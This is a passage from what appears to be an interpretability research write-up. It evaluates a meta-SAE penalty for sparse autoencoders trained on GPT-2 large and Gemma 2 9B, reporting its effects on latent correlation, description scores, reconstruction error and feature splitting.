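Training adds the average penalty, multiplied by a coefficient, to the ordinary loss. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of unit length, the penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly and 0.37 for one that it cannot reconstruct at all. Training alternates between ten steps that update the main autoencoder, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps that train the meta-SAE on the new directions.

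Levinson trained dictionaries of 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, with a meta-SAE of 1,800 latents, and kept L0 at 64. At the best of nine settings, the correlation between the firing of two latents was 7.5% closer to zero on average than in an ordinary dictionary. A language model's descriptions of the latents also became more useful for telling real examples from altered ones, with the score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Squared error rose by 9.3%. At the highest coefficient, the error rose by up to 20% and the latents became more correlated.

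The 7.5% reduction in average correlation depends on which ordinary dictionary serves as the baseline. The one used had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four others averaged 0.00215. If the figures are comparable, the reduction against those four is only about 2%. The descriptions also improved unevenly, since only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher.

The individual examples show more splitting with the penalty. An ordinary dictionary had one latent for "too", which covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalized dictionary had one for each sense. Both new latents had lower description scores (0.68 and 0.17) than the one they replaced (0.73). The word "let" went from one latent to three, for suggestions, transitions and permission. Levinson found these cases by searching for ordinary latents that fired together with several penalized ones. This search could not find latents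 that the penalty had merged.

The form of the penalty may explain why it favors finer latents. Suppose the meta-SAE has learned the direction $g$ that two variants share. A broad latent along $g$ then receives the full penalty of 1. A fine latent along $g + cu$ receives a penalty of 0.82 at $c = 0.5$, because $g$ accounts for only 80% of its squared length. A penalty meant to break up composed latents can therefore be largest for the broad latents that Matryoshka training protects.

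Levinson did not measure absorption, so we do not know whether general latents such as "starts with S" became more or less complete. Description scores showed a similar gain on Gemma 2 9B at the same setting, but Levinson calls these results only directional because training had not fully converged and the correlation measurements were mixed.
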